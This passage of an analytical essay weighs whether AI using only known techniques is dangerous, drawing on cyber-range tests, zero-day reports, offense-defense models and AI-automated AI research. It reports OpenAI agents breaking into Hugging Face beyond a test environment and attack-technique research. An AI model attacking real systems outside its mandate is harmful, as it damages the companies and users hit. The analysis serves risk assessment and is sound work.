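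This fits poorly with the sign reading, under which a system without general ability should have got stuck much earlier. But it also resembles the poor strategic judgment that Anthropic saw in Mythos 5. An attacker can be very good at breaking into systems and still choose a target for a bad reason.

SANS Internet Storm Center advised readers to treat OpenAI's early statements as marketing until someone corroborated them. METR has since corroborated some of them. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 complete records of what agents did and thought. METR accepted free use of OpenAI's models but no payment. It had to rely on AI agents, which it calls often unreliable, for much of the reading, and it didn't try to confirm OpenAI's own report. The messages and the numbers of agents are therefore better supported than the technical account of the break-in.

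The attack by OpenAI's agents did little damage. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to the tests. He also asks how the case differs from the Morris Worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet in 1988 and was also an experiment that got out of the lab. One difference relevant to novelty is that the worm could only repeat what its author had written, while OpenAI's agents decided what to do next based on what they found.

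### A simulated company network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how often AI cyberattacks succeed on simulated networks called ranges, which can be rerun, unlike the Hugging Face attack. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal sensitive data from a protected database. This takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

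Experts designed the range and put the flaws in it, so somebody already knows a route to the end. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a setup in which the model works mainly with a standard collection of security tools. The range therefore tests execution rather than discovery. The model has to carry out a long series of fairly familiar steps and work out how to continue when one fails, which is the ability that models lack according to the sign reading.

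AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be luck. But the newer version also finished a second range, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

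A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of finishing all 32. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 30% chance of finishing would get each step right about 96.3% of the time (0.963³² ≈ 0.30). To double its chance of finishing to 60%, it would need to get each step right about 98.4% of the time. It could do this by making fewer careless mistakes, without any new ideas.

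Older models had trouble putting the steps of an attack together. In a test that Anthropic describes, none of six models could complete a whole attack on any of ten simulated networks. When researchers gave them a special toolkit, models succeeded on nine of the ten. More recent models have finished AISI's range without that toolkit, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 complete nearly all of its 32 steps on average.

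The range is easier to attack than a real company's network in some important ways. It has no defenders or defensive software, the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm, and the attacker starts inside the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones.

A model that finishes a range three times in ten has about a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. A failed attempt on a range costs only computing time, which came to about $85 for a full-length run with Opus 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. In a real company, the first failure might alert the security team and end the attack.

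AISI also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. Only a planning failure would be a sign of how the model would do outside hacking, because poor planning would hinder it in any large undertaking.

Outside testers found a similar limit in a stronger model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but didn't succeed against fully hardened ones. However, OpenAI says its agents got into "hardened production environments" at Hugging Face. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", since a firm that takes security seriously can still leave working passwords exposed on the internet.

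### Zero-days as a borderline case

Criminals seem to have started using AI to find zero-days as well. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first attacker the company has identified with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this. According to HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors*, the flaw was a logic error in a popular administration tool, which trusted something it should have checked. Older automated scanners might have missed the error.

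One argument for calling this a discovery is that the tool's own developers didn't know about the flaw and no patch existed. METR counts such flaws as discoveries. Whether it was a deeper kind of discovery makes no practical difference to the victim.

Someone who doesn't count finding a zero-day as a novel discovery can point out that misplaced trust is one of the oldest mistakes in programming. A burglar who notices that a house's back window doesn't close properly may be the only person who knows this, but he hasn't discovered anything about windows in general. Similarly, most zero-days are new examples of a known type of mistake, and people find them by known methods, such as reading the code carefully or feeding a program unusual input.

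Finding these flaws with AI also looks routine now. METR quotes Anthropic's account of giving Mythos Preview a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to asking it to find a security flaw in a program. Engineers with no formal security training left it running overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. METR warns that a generic request can hide expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model or checking the result. But if most of that expertise is now in the model, using that expertise has become routine for the person who asks.

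The three questions about novelty are useful because they can be answered without deciding what counts as "discovery". A typical zero-day is absent from the public record, but finding it takes no new concept, and a quick test is enough to confirm it. The answers are different for other kinds of attack.

| What the attacker uses | Absent from the public record? | Needs a new concept? | Needs new experimental evidence? |
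|---|---|---|---|
| A published flaw that the victim hasn't fixed | No | No | Only to check that it works there |
| A zero-day of a familiar type | Yes | No | A quick test, often on a copy |
| A new technique within a known family | Yes | Debatable | Yes, often on many real systems |
| A new class of flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In 2018, researchers revealed a new class of vulnerability by showing that computer chips could leak secrets through the guesses they make to run faster. Nobody involved in the cases above has reported that an AI system found anything comparable.

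AI has had some success inventing new attack techniques. James Kettle, director of research at PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing websites, built a system to find out whether AI could do this. *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* (Hughes, 2026) explains that Kettle had the system follow his own research process on a family of web attacks he had studied for four years. The system generated and tested tens of thousands of possible techniques, and some of those that worked had never occurred to Kettle, according to Risky Business' *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026).

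In Boden's terms this looks like exploration, since the system searched an area whose outlines Kettle already knew. The system also depended on him. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026) notes that ordinary code or a human researcher handled some parts better than the model did. More background could make the model less inventive, because it stuck too closely to the techniques it had just read about. A skeptic can reasonably say that Kettle supplied the research strategy, but an attacker with the same skill could supply it too.

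The skeptic's argument that AI isn't dangerous because it hasn't made novel discoveries is hard to sustain, whether or not zero-days count as such discoveries. If they do, AI systems have made many, and Astra apparently reached OpenAI's Critical category by finding them. If they don't, hundreds of agents broke into a real company without any novel discovery that anyone has identified.

None of these cases came close to causing severe harm, so a cyberattack that did might still need something more. But the obstacle in Irregular's tests was good defenses, and an attacker might not need a new class of flaw to get past them. More flaws of familiar types, or one employee's carelessness, might be enough.

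## Whether AI limited to known techniques favours defenders

A skeptic can argue that defenders have little to fear from AI attackers that rely on familiar kinds of flaws, because defenders already know about those flaws or can learn about them. Defenders have had time to develop countermeasures against old methods. As a group, they have far more money than criminals, and they can inspect their own systems openly, while intruders have to work in secret. On this view, defenders should come out ahead if both sides get the same AI.

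This would support premise 2, because attackers could then cause a catastrophe only with a method that defenders had never seen. The argument that civilization has survived every known method relies on past evidence, while this one gives a reason to expect civilization to keep surviving those methods once everyone has AI.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this view. They write that powerful AI often helps defenders more than attackers, since defenders can search their own systems and fix the flaws first. Google, for example, has added language models to its fuzzers, which are programs that feed software unusual input until something breaks. They also warn that if companies train models to refuse to look for bugs, defenders will lose a useful tool while determined attackers train their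 own.

Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, cites fuzzers as a precedent. For years, fuzzers have been better than any unaided human at finding some flaws, and anyone can download them, yet they became mainly defensive tools. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that AI discovers nothing, so their case doesn't depend on premise 1. They also concede that an attacker can use a new tool at once, while a large organization adopts it slowly.

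### An old trick done better

People can gain a great deal from AI without learning anything that is new to the world. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, show this for phishing, in which attackers send emails that trick employees into letting them in. A phishing campaign succeeds unnoticed if at least one person clicks and nothing raises the alarm. If an attacker sends *N* messages, the chance of this is

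[1 − (1 − *c*)ᴺ] × (1 − *r*)ᴺ,

where *c* is the chance that a message gets a click and *r* is the chance that a person or a program reports it. Sending more messages makes a click more likely, but it also makes a report more likely.

AI could help attackers by improving phishing, a technique that is decades old. Lohn and Jackson assume that about 3% of ordinary phishing messages get a click. The attacker then does best by sending 26 messages, which gives a 28% chance of getting in unnoticed. If AI could write every message as well as a person who had studied the victim, they assume that 30% would get a click. Sending nine messages would then give an 84% chance, three times as high.

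Defenders can improve too. If their software could detect a quarter of the better messages, the attacker's best chance would fall back to 28%, though Lohn and Jackson say this may be too optimistic. Both sides already know how phishing works, so the result depends on whose tools improve more.

### Known is not the same as fixed

A countermeasure protects only the people who have put it in place. Suppose a software company publishes a patch for a flaw in a million machines, and half of the remaining vulnerable machines install it every 30 days. After *t* days, the share still exposed is 2^(−*t*/30), so an attack ready after 30 days could reach 500,000 machines, and one ready after a day could reach about 977,000. AI can therefore help the attacker by preparing the attack sooner, even if it discovers nothing new about the flaw.

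Defenders would have to install patches 30 times as fast to cancel this gain. If AI made them only ten times as fast, 79% of the machines would still be exposed when the one-day attack arrived.

Attacks this fast may already be happening. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported campaign in which hundreds of AI agents worked on recently disclosed flaws in the software PaperCut and achieved their first real break-in in under four hours.

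Patching has often been slower than in the example. Lohn and Jackson estimate that for a typical flaw, half of the machines had the patch after about 100 days. At that pace, 81% of machines would still be exposed after 30 days, so having an attack ready after one day instead would help the attacker less than in the example. But attackers don't write exploits for every flaw, and AI could change that. From past data on flaws that became public before a patch existed, Lohn and Jackson estimate that the share of systems that were both unpatched and open to an existing exploit peaked at 41%. If attackers could immediately write an exploit for every new flaw, that share would start near 100%.

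AI can also write patches. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI found 77% of the flaws that organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). For real software, though, the slow part is usually installing the patch, because some systems can't go offline and owners worry that an update will break something. In the data Lohn and Jackson used, 78% of patches existed before the flaw became public.

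### Where the money is

Defenders as a group outspend attackers, but a bank's security budget doesn't protect a hospital. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for organizations that depend on old software and have too few security staff. Attackers can choose to target them. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and want public investment in defending them.

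Legitimate access gives defenders an advantage because a company can examine source code that it keeps secret. This helps less with open-source software, whose code attackers can also read, and it helps only if someone has time to examine the code.

Unreliable AI is also more useful to attackers than to defenders. A failed exploit usually wastes a few seconds, but a bad update can shut down a hospital's computers. A tool that is right nine times out of ten may therefore be good enough for a criminal but too risky for the hospital.

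### Garfinkel and Dafoe's turning point

Even defenders with more money can lose ground when AI improves both sides equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, explain why with a simple model of zero-days. Suppose a system has *N* flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*, and each side's finds are a random selection. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. As long as neither side has found everything, the expected number of these is

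*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*.

For a system with ten flaws, this gives the following results.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days for an attacker who finds as many | Zero-days for an attacker who finds half as many |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the defender always puts in twice as much effort as the attacker. But if AI doubles what both sides find, from two flaws to four for the defender and from one to two for the attacker, the attacker's zero-days still rise from 0.8 to 1.2. At first, both sides find only a few flaws, with little overlap. Later, the defender has found so many that the attacker has few left to find. In this model, the attacker's zero-days start to fall once the defender has found half of the flaws, or sooner if the attacker puts in more than twice the defender's effort.

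Garfinkel and Dafoe compare finding software flaws to building a wall along a border. An attacker can go around half a wall, so a whole wall is worth much more than twice as much. They conclude that better search tools would decisively favor defense if defenders could use them to find a large majority of their flaws, faster than new ones appear. AI could make it harder to keep up with new flaws, because AI coding assistants can add flaws to the software they help write.

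The model's assumptions favour defenders, because a flaw no longer counts once the defender finds it. In the patching example, the defender has already found the flaw, but most machines are still exposed a week later.

But the skeptic can also use the model to make a good reply. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that defenders benefit if both sides tend to find the same flaws. An AI limited to known techniques might lead both sides to the same flaws. If two copies of it searched a program in the same order, a defender who searched first and for at least as long could fix every flaw the attacker would have found.

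Lohn and Jackson give a related reason to think that uncreative AI would help defenders. As people or programs search the same software, the rate at which they find new flaws falls roughly in proportion to *t*^(−α), where *t* is the time spent searching. α was between 2 and 4 for simple fuzzers and about 0.4 for people who report flaws to companies for rewards. After 100 weeks, those people would still find flaws at 16% of their initial rate, while a fuzzer with an α of 2 would be down to 0.01%. A defender can therefore run a fuzzer before release and remove nearly everything that an attacker's fuzzer would find, whereas a more creative tool keeps finding new flaws for both sides.

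The skeptic's argument is strongest for an AI as limited as a fuzzer. Today's models are probably less limited, since the criminal zero-day Google gave as an example was a logic error that older scanners might have missed.

Cosandal and colleagues also account for the time it takes to patch. In their main model, attackers gather around each flaw until defenders fix it. The expected number of break-ins per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover flaws and the rate at which they clear the patch backlog. In their numerical example, where AI improves attack and defense by the same factor, patching keeps up with the growth in attackers but discovery falls behind.

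This can happen because the number of attackers grows by arrivals minus departures. Suppose that for every ten attackers working on a flaw, three join and two leave each week, so the group grows by one. If AI doubles the number joining to six and two still leave, the group grows by four. Defenders who only doubled their own speed could then fall behind. The infinite result shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from letting the number of attackers grow forever. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers lose interest in a flaw over time.

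### More flaws found, few more exploited

The number of disclosed software flaws rose sharply in 2026. METR counted them for several widely used products, including OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and cURL, a tool for transferring data.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in all of 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | 2026 flaws with a reported link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by August 5 | 18 confirmed, 9 unverified |
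| cURL | 9 | 36 by June 24 | 15 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by August 4 | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by August 11 | 26 |

In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed flaws was 45% higher than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers are known to have used was only 10% higher, according to *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck (Garrity, 2026). Of 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had used only 14, about the same share as for flaws in general.

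Companies usually disclose a flaw when they have a patch for it, so more disclosures should leave fewer secret flaws for attackers. This might suggest that defenders are ahead. Garrity thinks that access to advanced models is, for now, more likely to help defenders, and that the danger of AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped.

Part of the 45% isn't new risk, though. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, FIRST, an association of security teams, cites three causes: AI-assisted discovery, a surge in reports through the coding site GitHub, and VulnCheck's own work assigning catalog numbers to a backlog of older flaws. If attackers ignore most of the backlog, clearing it makes the share of flaws they exploit look smaller without making anyone safer.

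Garrity also warns that exploitation often comes to light months or years after disclosure. If half of the flaws newly exploited in a normal half-year were disclosed in that same half-year, and attackers kept using the same share of flaws, a 45% rise in disclosures would at first raise exploitation by only about 22%. Exploitation actually rose by 10%, so delay could explain much of the gap between the rises in disclosure and exploitation, but perhaps not all of it.

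The best evidence in defenders' favour is that about 200 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026 were known to be in use by attackers within 31 days, close to Garrity's figures for 2024 and 2025. Delay affects this figure much less, and it should have risen if AI had greatly increased the number of quick attacks on new flaws. However, the median time from disclosure to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers may have become faster, or they may have had more new flaws to use.

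None of these figures measures harm. A flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand, and spies who use a flaw quietly may not appear in the data at all. Defenders also seem to be struggling to keep up. In *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), scaveza, of the security company Tenable's product team, summarizes Verizon's annual report on data breaches as showing that defenders are fixing flaws more slowly while attackers are exploiting them faster.

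Anthropic's figures point to a similar bottleneck. The company said in May that Claude had identified 23,019 possible flaws through Project Glasswing, its program for finding flaws in important software. Garrity could match only 126 of them to published flaws. He takes this as a sign of hype, and many of the findings may be trivial or wrong. But some may be real flaws that nobody has checked or fixed yet.

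The counts also can't show whether defenders have passed Garfinkel and Dafoe's turning point, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. If defenders had found nearly all of them, the number of new discoveries should fall even if people kept searching just as hard, but it was still rising in August.

### Vaccines are slower than patches

Narayanan and Kapoor extend their argument to biology, where the delay between having a remedy and protecting people is much longer than in software. A software company can send a patch to every customer overnight at almost no cost per copy. A vaccine has to be tested in trials, manufactured, and injected into each person.

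Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorize the first Covid vaccines in Britain and the United States until December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days. Meanwhile, an outbreak that doubled every week would grow from one case to over a million in 20 weeks if nobody changed their behavior.

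People can be just as exposed when a countermeasure is old. The smallpox vaccine is more than two hundred years old, but countries stopped routine vaccination after eradicating the disease, so most people alive today have never had it. Governments keep stocks of the vaccine, which would help a great deal in an outbreak, but they would still have to distribute it faster than the virus spread.

Masks and other protective equipment can work even against a disease that nobody has identified. But hospitals ran short of them in 2020 because factories couldn't make enough quickly enough. A government can avoid most of this delay by stockpiling equipment, which doesn't require a discovery either.

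Tabarrok (2023) opens *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* by imagining one person who fears AI-made bioweapons and another who replies that he can ask his AI for a vaccine. Tabarrok is somewhat reassured by history, because the rate of deaths in conflict shows no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects that conflict deaths don't measure this balance. That seems right, since the number of deaths also depends on how often people choose to fight. A long record of wars is also weak evidence about engineered pandemics, which nobody has yet caused.

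Biology favors defenders before an attack, because attackers need materials, equipment and practical skill, and can't quickly test whether a weapon works. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. But once a contagious disease is spreading, the pathogen reproduces on its own, while defenders have to manufacture everything they use.

### When the argument holds

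The argument is strongest for software such as a web browser, if its maker gets the best AI models early, uses them to find most of the flaws before release, and updates users' machines automatically. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, thinks AI could help defenders more than attackers if it does defensive work reliably and defenders keep up with the faster discovery of flaws, but says this is "far from guaranteed".

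Early access may not last long. Narayanan and Kapoor think that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A three-month head start is plenty for a browser that updates itself overnight, but not for a hospital that takes 100 days to patch half of its machines.

The argument is weak where defenders can't update quickly, as with old industrial equipment, and weaker still for a contagious disease that has already started to spread. To support premise 2, the argument would have to hold for every target whose failure could cause a catastrophe, because an attacker can look for a target where it fails. If a country had a thousand such targets and defended 99% of them well, ten would be vulnerable to an attacker using only known techniques.

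## Whether AI can speed up AI research without new ideas

AI companies do a lot of work that requires no invention, and AI could speed up progress by doing that work faster. Runaway self-improvement might still require somebody to invent a better kind of model than companies build now.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the machines and oversee training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. An AI needs no new ideas to write code, tune settings or run experiments designed by people, but it needs judgment to choose a good question and may need to make a discovery to invent a method.

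### One big change and many small ones

By one estimate, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find out which changes were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular improvements, such as better ways of adjusting the model during training. Most of these improvements individually cut the computation by a factor of less than two, and all of them together cut it by a factor of less than ten.

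The Transformer, the network design published in 2017 that all the leading models still use, made a much bigger difference. Its advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with the amount of computation. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending this trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352.

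Another large gain came in 2022, when researchers corrected earlier advice on how to divide computing power between making a model larger and training it on more text. Gundlach and colleagues credit this correction with a 3.7-fold gain in efficiency (1.9 doublings) and the smaller improvements with a 2.6-fold gain (1.4 doublings). The Transformer provided about 8.5 doublings, so together with the correction it accounts for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

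If progress continues like this, a system that can make only small improvements won't make much progress, which supports the skeptic. But the largest models in these experiments were a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model, so the factor of 352 depends on a long extrapolation. The study also stops in 2023, before developers learned to train models to reason at length. The 2022 correction required careful measurement but no new concept, so an AI that runs experiments well might have made it. Even the Transformer drew on attention, a technique earlier translation systems had used, so people who see invention as combining existing ideas can count it as an example.

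Small improvements can also add up. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's report on an analysis by METR, 82 improvements together made training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4.4% each. The contest measures time, so it also rewards making the same computation run faster, and Gundlach and colleagues left out speedups of this kind. Contributors told METR that they spent most of their hours on ideas that didn't work. An AI that can test ideas quickly could help a great deal, even if none of the ideas is profound.

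Anthropic sees the whole field this way, writing that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart and that in between "most progress is incremental". That may be true of how researchers spend their time, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, one rare idea can contribute more than all the small steps that follow it.

### When people still do part of the work

Suppose 20% of AI research needs human insight and AI makes the rest instantaneous. A project that used to take 100 days would still take 20, so the total speed-up could not exceed 5 times. If only 5% of the work needed human insight, the limit would be 20 times. In general, if *h* is the share that people must do and AI does the rest *s* times as fast, the total speed-up is

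1 ÷ [*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*].

Under Amdahl's law, if AI does its part ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is about 3.6 times when people do 20% of the work and 6.9 times when they do 5%.

In 2025, Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve had made one important piece of its Gemini training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. These figures imply that this piece took up only about 5% of the training time, so even an instantaneous version would have cut the total by no more than that.

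The calculation assumes that the human share of the work is fixed, but a company might replace some insight with more experiments. If experiments become very cheap, a researcher can test all 50 ideas instead of spending a week thinking about which to try. An AI that suggests ideas could also shorten this thinking, even if a person still makes the final choice.

The calculation also leaves out the computing power that experiments require. Suppose that researchers spend 20 of the project's 100 days thinking, 50 writing code and 30 waiting for experiments to finish on a fixed number of chips. If AI wrote the code instantly, the project would only go twice as fast. Researchers might also wait longer for chips, because they would have more time to propose experiments.

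Even so, a fivefold limit is not very reassuring, because OpenAI uses a fivefold speed-up as one sign of its highest level of self-improvement danger.

### Anthropic's figures

Much of the public evidence on how far AI has taken over AI research comes from Anthropic, which is describing its own product. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

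The company warns that this isn't a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was. A developer that has already tuned its code can't expect to make it 52 times as fast. The test is still good evidence that Claude has become much better at engineering towards a fixed score.

Anthropic's engineers also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March survey of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic thinks both figures overstate the gain. Some of the delay has moved to code review, because people struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

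In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully on its own in any area the company measured. Anthropic based the figure on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to assess AI's work is risky.

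If that 26% of the work took no time and nothing else changed, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude leads or collaborates on more than 90% of the work. It could also be smaller, because supervision takes time and the work Claude leads may not be what was slowing progress.

Anthropic sets its danger threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. By early October 2026, the company had not announced that any model had reached it. Progress could still speed up considerably before AI can do all of the research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticizes the company's February risk report, which covers models up to Opus 4.6, for missing this possibility.

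Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment. It picked out 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and had several models suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Claude therefore seems useful as a second opinion, but these results don't show that it has better judgment than the researchers.

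### Good engineering and rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested judgment more directly. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

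The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One experiment had similar results when repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

The agents seem to have struggled more with carrying out research than with coming up with ideas. They proposed approaches much like those in the original papers, and originality was the highest score on one paper and tied for highest on the other. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. When AI reviewers pointed out flaws, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research.

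These failures suggest that an AI could propose a good method and abandon it after a bad test. That supports the sign reading more than the path reading, because the agents handled setbacks badly but didn't need an idea no one had had before.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who helped lead the study, had already argued that AI is a normal technology, so the result suits their position. But they didn't grade the papers, and the agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance either.

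Agents have done much better on a research question with a numerical score. Anthropic asked Claude agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could achieve if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and the scoring. The methods didn't work as well on full-sized models.

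The score may explain much of the difference, since models do best where they can check their own results. AI companies can turn some of their research into problems with a score, but somebody still has to choose a score that rewards real progress.

### Seven public records

If AI were already making algorithms improve much faster, the change might appear in public records of how well algorithms perform. Seven such records go back many years.

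| Record | What it measures | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model | Regular since September 2025, with a fairly small share credited to AI |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train a program to recognize images | AI set the latest acknowledged record, cutting the time by about 23% |
| Hutter Prize | How far a program can compress text from Wikipedia | Two new records in 2024 |
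| Gurobi | Speed of commercial software for planning and scheduling problems | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the releases of 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a standard set of similar problems | Largest waves of progress in 2019 and 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | Steady gains, averaging about 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Matrix multiplication exponent | How the work grows as the tables of numbers get larger | A tiny improvement in 2024, proved by people |

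None of the seven shows a clear acceleration, which is surprising if AI is as good at optimization as its makers' tests suggest. This may be because some of these programs have little room left to improve, or because people have spent much less on running AI for these problems than on looking for software flaws.

Only the two speedruns measure how fast people can train neural networks, so the other records are weak evidence about AI research. AI companies also have good reason to keep their best training methods secret. The records are therefore evidence against a large acceleration that anyone can produce with a public model, but not against one inside a company.

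### When better software does more of the research

Amdahl's law doesn't allow for feedback, in which AI makes AI better and the improved AI then does more research. Let *A* be the level of a company's software, meaning how much it can achieve with a given amount of computing power, and let *L* be the amount of research labor. Suppose *A* grows at a proportional rate of

*A*^(−*b*) × *L*^*c*.

The number *b* measures how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better. The number *c* measures how much extra labor speeds up progress. If *c* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but *c* is lower if they get in each other's way or duplicate work.

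If AI does the research, and better software lets the same chips do proportionally more of it, then *L* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(*c* − *b*). If *c* is larger than *b*, the extra labor more than makes up for the harder problems, and growth accelerates. If *b* is larger, software keeps improving but at a falling rate. The table shows how long successive doublings of *A* would take if the first took 12 months.

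| Difference between *c* and *b* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* is larger by 0.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 6.9 |
| Equal | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| *b* is larger by 0.2 | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 20.9 |

In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. Real software can't improve without limit, so the formula must stop working at some point. For instance, if a program already gets half of the possible performance out of its chips, using them more efficiently can at most double its speed.

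The formula also assumes that AI can take over the human share of the work. Suppose instead that people must still do 20% of it, which limits effective research labor to five times its present level. If *b* and *c* are both 1, progress would at first be five times as fast, but it would return to its original pace once software had become five times as good, unless the company kept adding researchers or chips. If software efficiency had been tripling each year, that fivefold improvement would take about nine months instead of eighteen.

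Computing power for experiments is left out here as well. If a thousand AI researchers already keep every chip busy, another thousand will add little, which in effect pushes *c* towards zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and the final training runs of its models only 10%. It is unclear how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. The paper cites one attempt to measure this, which was inconclusive.

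The history of the Transformer also suggests that an AI searching for major improvements through small experiments might overlook them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that is much better at large scale may look only slightly better in a small experiment.

### Nine percent or fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into a fuller version of the formula. Their lead author works at METR, which studies the dangers of AI and supported the work financially. They use estimates that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the staff and computing power behind it. For growth to stay steady in the simple formula, *c* times the growth rate of *L* must equal *b* times the growth rate of *A*. Since *A* and *L* have grown at about the same rate, *b* and *c* should be about equal. Whether growth accelerates then depends on how much research effort rises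 when the models improve.

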